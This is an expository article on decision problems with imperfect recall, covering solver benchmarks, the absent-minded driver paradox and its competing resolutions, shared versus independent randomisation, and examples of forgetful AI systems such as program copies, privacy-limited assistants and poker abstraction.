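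Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, explain that, conversely, any such maximisation problem can be written as a decision problem for a forgetful player. One of their examples is 2x²y − 3xyz, with x, y and z between 0 and 1. In a matching game, these variables are the probabilities of saying yes at three information sets, and chance picks one of two branches with equal probability. On one branch, the player answers twice at the x set and once at the y set, and gets 4 for saying yes every time. On the other, the player answers once at each of the three sets and gets −6 for saying yes every time. The player gets 0 at all other endings. The x² term arises because one play visits the x set twice, so absent-mindedness corresponds to higher powers of a variable.

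Tewolde and colleagues tested algorithms on 61 such problems, some with trees of more than 20 million points. They included random trees, tests of a simulated agent, and a version of the game Battleship in which the player forgets every shot that missed. Gurobi, a commercial solver that guarantees the best solution if it finishes, finished on only about 28% of the problems. It failed on simulation problems with more than about 100,000 points and on other problems with more than about 20,000.

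The other algorithms had the easier task of finding a first-order optimum, a strategy at which the payoff has no upward slope for any allowed change in the probabilities at any information set. Such a strategy may be far from the best. For example, if both players in Kuhn's game choose with equal probabilities at every move, player 1 is at a first-order optimum with a payoff of 1, although plan (1,2) would give him 2. Tewolde and colleagues construct a problem in which all their first-order methods end up arbitrarily far below the best payoff. In their main results, however, these methods also found the best strategy on the problems that Gurobi finished.

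The standard method is projected gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the probabilities a small step in the direction that improves the payoff, then adjusts them to make them valid again. This requires choosing a step size, which regret matching does not. For each action, regret matching keeps a running total of how much better that action would have done than the current strategy, then plays actions in proportion to their positive totals. A variant called RM+ resets negative totals to zero after every round.

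RM+ reached a first-order optimum on 90% of the instances within the time and iteration limits, compared with 72% for gradient descent, and it often found strategies with higher payoffs. Tewolde and colleagues report that regret matching was often faster by orders of magnitude, but among the individual problems that both methods finished and for which they list running times, RM+ was at most about nine times faster. On a random tree with 23 million points, for instance, RM+ took 23 minutes and gradient descent took 3 hours and 37 minutes.

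AMSGrad, a version of gradient descent that adapts its step sizes, reached a first-order optimum on 98% of the instances, even more often than RM+. But Tewolde and colleagues tried 27 combinations of settings for AMSGrad on each problem and kept the best, whereas RM+ had no settings to tune.

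## The absent-minded driver, forgetful agents and copies

Kuhn's definition of a game rules out absent-mindedness, in which one play can pass through the same information set twice. In his games, randomising at each move therefore never beats drawing a whole plan at random, but it can in games that allow absent-mindedness.

### Two exits that look alike

Piccione and Rubinstein gave the standard example of absent-mindedness. A driver plans her trip home along a highway with two exits. The first exit leads to a disastrous area (payoff 0) and the second leads home (payoff 4). If she takes neither, she spends the night at a motel (payoff 1). The exits look the same, and when she reaches one she cannot remember whether she has already passed the other. Both decision points therefore belong to one information set, and a single play can pass through both.

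The driver cannot tell the two exits apart, so her only pure strategies are always exiting, which earns 0, and always continuing, which earns 1. With a mixed strategy, she picks one of these at random at the bar, so she earns at most 1. Neither pure strategy gets her home, because she would have to continue at the first exit and leave at the second.

With a behavioural strategy, she makes a new draw at each exit. If she continues with probability p each time, she gets home with probability p(1 − p) and ends up at the motel with probability p². Her expected payoff is

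4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p².

The slope of this curve is 4 − 6p, so her expected payoff peaks at p = 2/3, where it is 4/3. Even if she tosses a fair coin at each exit, her expected payoff is 1.25.

Neither mixed nor behavioural strategies can reproduce everything the other kind does. If the driver picks one of her two pure strategies with equal probability, she takes the first exit half the time, reaches the motel half the time and never gets home. A behavioural strategy that sometimes leads to the first exit and sometimes to the motel must also sometimes lead home.

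Piccione and Rubinstein prove a result they credit to Isbell, that in a one-player problem randomising at each move can beat every pure strategy only if the player is absent-minded. Without absent-mindedness, each play includes at most one action from any information set, so the expected payoff is linear in the probabilities there. Replacing those probabilities with the best single action, one information set at a time, produces a pure strategy that is at least as good. With absent-mindedness, some ending requires two different actions at the same information set. If that ending has payoff 1 and all others have payoff 0, every pure strategy yields 0, while a behavioural strategy that gives every action some probability yields more.

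### Changing the plan on the road

The example became famous because the driver's best plan seems to stop being the best once she is on the highway. Suppose she cannot randomise, so she plans to continue, which earns 1. When she reaches an exit, she considers it equally likely to be either one, since her plan takes her past both. Leaving the highway would then earn 0 or 4 with equal probability, an average of 2. Yet her preferences have not changed, and she has learned nothing, because she always knew that she would reach an exit. Her reasoning is also circular, because if she exits whenever she can, she must be at the first exit, where she should continue.

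The conflict remains if she can randomise. A driver who continues with probability 2/3 reaches the first exit on every trip and the second on two trips out of three, so 3/5 of all her visits are to the first exit. Suppose that she can now choose a new p for the current exit and any later one. Her expected payoff is

(3/5)(4p − 3p²) + (2/5)(4 − 3p),

which is 1.6 at p = 2/3 but 1.8 at p = 1/3. She would like to exit more often than she planned. The only probability of continuing that she would never want to revise in this way is 4/9, which is worth only about 1.19 when she is still at the bar.

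Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, replied that there is no inconsistency. In their view, she can decide only what to do at the exit where she is, and must take her behaviour at the other one as given. Suppose she continues there with probability 2/3. Her options at the current exit are then:

- Exit: she gets 0 at the first exit and 4 at the second, so she expects (3/5) × 0 + (2/5) × 4 = 1.6.
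- Continue: from the first exit she goes on to the second, where she averages (2/3) × 1 + (1/3) × 4 = 2. From the second exit she goes on to the motel and gets 1. She expects (3/5) × 2 + (2/5) × 1 = 1.6.

Since the two options are equally good, she has no reason to depart from her plan. Only a plan to continue with probability 2/3 is stable in this way. If her usual probability of continuing were higher, she would prefer to exit, and if it were lower, she would prefer to continue.

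This reply assumes that the driver believes she is at the first exit with probability 3/5, a figure that comes from counting visits. Piccione and Rubinstein also consider a belief based on trips, which splits each trip's probability equally among the exits she reaches on it. The first exit then has probability 2/3. The expected payoff is 5/3 from continuing and 4/3 from exiting, so the driver would want to abandon her plan after all.

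Counting visits raises the driver's valuation of her trip from 4/3 in the bar to 1.6 when she reaches an exit, although she knew she would reach one. *The Forgetful Passenger* (Aumann, Hart and Perry, 1997) explains a similar jump with a passenger who has no control over the car. The car leaves the highway with probability 1/2 at each of two identical exits. At the start, the passenger gives it a 1/4 chance of reaching the end of the highway, but at an exit this rises to 1/3. A $30 ticket that pays $100 if the car reaches the end is therefore worth buying at an exit but not at the start.

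The passenger cannot buy only at the first exit, however, because the exits look the same. A passenger who buys at every exit holds one ticket if the car leaves at the first exit and two if it goes further, so they hold more tickets on the trips where a ticket can win. This policy gains $5 on average, even if we calculate the average before the trip starts. So the change in probability gives the passenger no reason to abandon a plan made at the start.

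Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, are not persuaded that the driver controls only her current action. They ask why she should assume that changing her mind now will not affect what she does when identical circumstances arise again. They also think the paradox is strongest when she cannot randomise. Aumann and colleagues' test then has no stable answer, because she should continue at this exit if she exits at the other, and exit here if she continues there.

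Wei Dai raises the same difficulty in a forum post also called *The Absent-Minded Driver*, and asks why the driver should not work out the best plan again at each exit and follow it. Updateless decision theory recommends this because it judges a policy by its expected payoff from the start. It gives the right answer whether or not she can randomise. One drawback, acknowledged in the discussion below the post, is that her belief about where she is no longer affects her decision.

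Gilboa (1997), in *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox*, attributes the paradox to the way the problem is modelled. He argues that no information set should contain two points on the same path, and replaces the driver with two agents, one acting at each exit. Each is equally likely to act first, and each takes the other's behaviour as given. If both behave alike, the only equilibrium is to continue with probability 2/3. There is also an equilibrium in which one agent always exits and the other always continues. Its expected payoff is 2, because half the time the agent who continues comes first and the other then takes the exit home. The original driver cannot do this because she cannot tell which agent she is. Piccione and Rubinstein doubt that anyone in her position would think of herself as two people.

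### Shared coins and separate coins

In Kuhn's game, player 1's two decisions belong to different information sets. The same is true of decisions made by two bridge partners, or by a software agent that loses its notes between tasks. Whoever acts knows which part of the plan to follow, so a shared coin tossed beforehand can help. In Kuhn's game, it raises the guarantee from 1 to 2.

Identical copies, by contrast, need to randomise independently. Suppose two copies of a program each choose left or right without communicating, and they earn 1 if they choose differently and 0 otherwise. Neither copy can tell which one it is. In a game tree, their moves lie on the same path and in the same information set, so this is formally absent-mindedness, although neither copy has forgotten anything.

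Under any shared plan, both copies do the same thing and earn 0. A shared coin does not help, since it only settles which side they both choose. If each copy instead chooses left with probability p by an independent draw, they differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which is highest at p = 1/2, where they earn 1/2. The draws have to be independent, because two copies that start the same random-number generator from the same seed would always match. Numbering the copies would work better, because they would then have two information sets, and the plan "copy 1 goes left, copy 2 goes right" would earn 1.

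Absent-mindedness does not always favour separate draws. Lambert and colleagues add a policeman to the driver's highway. He waits either at the first exit or at the end of the highway, and a camera at the second exit means he always catches her there. She gets 1 if she escapes and 0 if he catches her. If she continues with probability p at each exit, she escapes with probability p² when he waits at the first exit and 1 − p when he waits at the end. The most she can guarantee this way is about 0.38, where the two probabilities are equal. She can guarantee 1/2 by tossing one coin in advance to decide between always exiting and always continuing. Separate draws do worse because they sometimes make her take the second exit, which was the good outcome in the original problem.

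A player can draw a behavioural strategy at random before play and then randomise at each move with the probabilities it gives. Lambert and colleagues point out that these "mixed behavioral strategies" include both mixed and behavioural strategies. A pure strategy is a behavioural strategy whose probabilities are all 0 or 1, so drawing only among pure strategies gives a mixed strategy. Always drawing the same behavioural strategy gives that strategy.

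Some games require both shared and separate coins. Suppose a fair chance move decides whether the player faces Kuhn's game or the two-copies game, and the player learns which. The best mixed strategy secures (2 + 0)/2 = 1, and the best behavioural strategy secures (1 + 1/2)/2 = 3/4. A player who uses a shared coin in Kuhn's game and separate coins for the copies secures (2 + 1/2)/2 = 5/4.

| Game | Whole plan drawn at random | Separate draws at each move | Both |
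|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn's game | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Absent-minded driver | 1 | 4/3 | 4/3 |
| Driver and policeman | 1/2 | about 0.38 | 1/2 |
| Two copies | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Kuhn's game or two copies, by chance | 1 | 3/4 | 5/4 |

### Where AI systems forget

Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023), in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, give several reasons to model AI systems as forgetful, even though computers have plenty of reliable memory. Users may run many instances of the same program, none of which can access what the others know. A system spread over many machines may have to act on one machine without information it has on another. Developers may also test a system in simulations that it does not remember later.

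One of their examples closely resembles the two copies. A recommendation system runs on many people's phones, which cannot communicate with one another for a day, and its developers want to learn which content works. Under a pure strategy, every phone would show the same item and the developers would learn little, so each phone should randomise independently. If each phone chooses between two items with equal probability, two phones will together show both items half the time, and ten phones will do so more than 99% of the time.

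Some systems forget because they have to delete private data. Tewolde and colleagues describe a driving assistant that takes over when the human driver makes a serious error. It has to judge how good the driver is in general, but is not allowed to store information about them. Tewolde and colleagues' 2026 paper on algorithms describes a medical system that looks for blood donors. People may not want to disclose their HIV status or medical history unless the system deletes what it learns about anyone unsuitable. But if it also forgets whom it has asked, it may ask the same person again.

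In a small version of this problem, one of two people is a suitable donor and the system can make two enquiries. A fixed plan asks the same person both times and finds the donor with probability 1/2. Choosing whom to ask by tossing a fair coin each time raises this to 3/4. A system that remembered the first answer would always succeed.

Forgetting can also save computation. Poker programs can discard unimportant details of earlier play and use the freed capacity to model the present in more detail. Tewolde and colleagues (2024) note that this technique was a key component of the first superhuman programs for no-limit Texas hold'em.

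Because optimal strategies can be hard to find, researchers often settle for strategies that give the player no reason to deviate at any single information set. When several visits or copies share an information set, whether the player has a reason to deviate depends on which choices the deviation is taken to change. Under causal decision theory, the player assumes that the choices at other visits or by other copies still follow the original strategy, because the present choice does not cause them. Under evidential decision theory, the player assumes that those choices all change in the same way, because the present choice is evidence of what they will be.

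If both copies in the matching example are set to go left, a copy that considers going right expects 1 under the causal test and 0 under the evidential one. "Always left" still fails the evidential test, because tossing a fair coin would earn 1/2. The fair coin is the only strategy that passes either test.

But the tests can disagree. Tewolde and colleagues (2024) describe a highway with three identical exits, of which only the third has a positive payoff, 6. A driver who always exits gets 0. Under the causal test she has no reason to change, since if she continued once she would leave at the second exit and still get 0. Under the evidential test she should continue with probability 2/3 at every exit, which earns an average of 6 × (2/3)² × (1/3) = 8/9.

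Every optimal strategy passes the evidential test, and every strategy that passes the evidential test also passes the causal one. Without absent-mindedness, the two tests are equivalent. *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* (2024) points out that only Nash equilibria pass the evidential test if each player has just one information set. Every finite game has some combination of strategies that passes the causal test, but in games with several players there may be no combination that passes the evidential test.

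Besides bridge, Carminati and colleagues mention colluding poker players and security problems with several defenders as examples of teams with limited communication. Even a very limited message can help such a team. Piccione and Rubinstein imagine an officer who can see the battlefield and order the artillery to fire, but cannot describe what he sees. If player 1's first agent could send such an order in Kuhn's game, the second would know when to play risky, and the guarantee would rise to 3.

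Carminati and colleagues take a game in which team members cannot communicate during play and convert it into an equivalent game with perfect recall, which they call the belief game. We can picture the conversion as adding a coordinator who never sees the members' private information but gives them instructions for every case and remembers them. In Kuhn's game, the coordinator would first decide whether player 1 should continue if the left branch comes up, and then whether he should play risky at the last move. The coordinator can toss a coin for the first instruction and match the second to it, choosing "safe" after "stop" and "risky" after "continue". Because the coordinator forgets nothing, randomising at each step now works as well as randomising over whole plans.

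The belief game may be exponentially larger than the original, because the coordinator must cover every combination of cases. Carminati and colleagues reduce its size by representing each team's strategies as a graph in which different paths can lead to the same point. In their experiments, this was much faster than earlier methods when team members had little information that their partners lacked. Their method assumes that players always know how many actions have been taken, so it does not apply to the absent-minded driver or to copies that cannot tell themselves apart.
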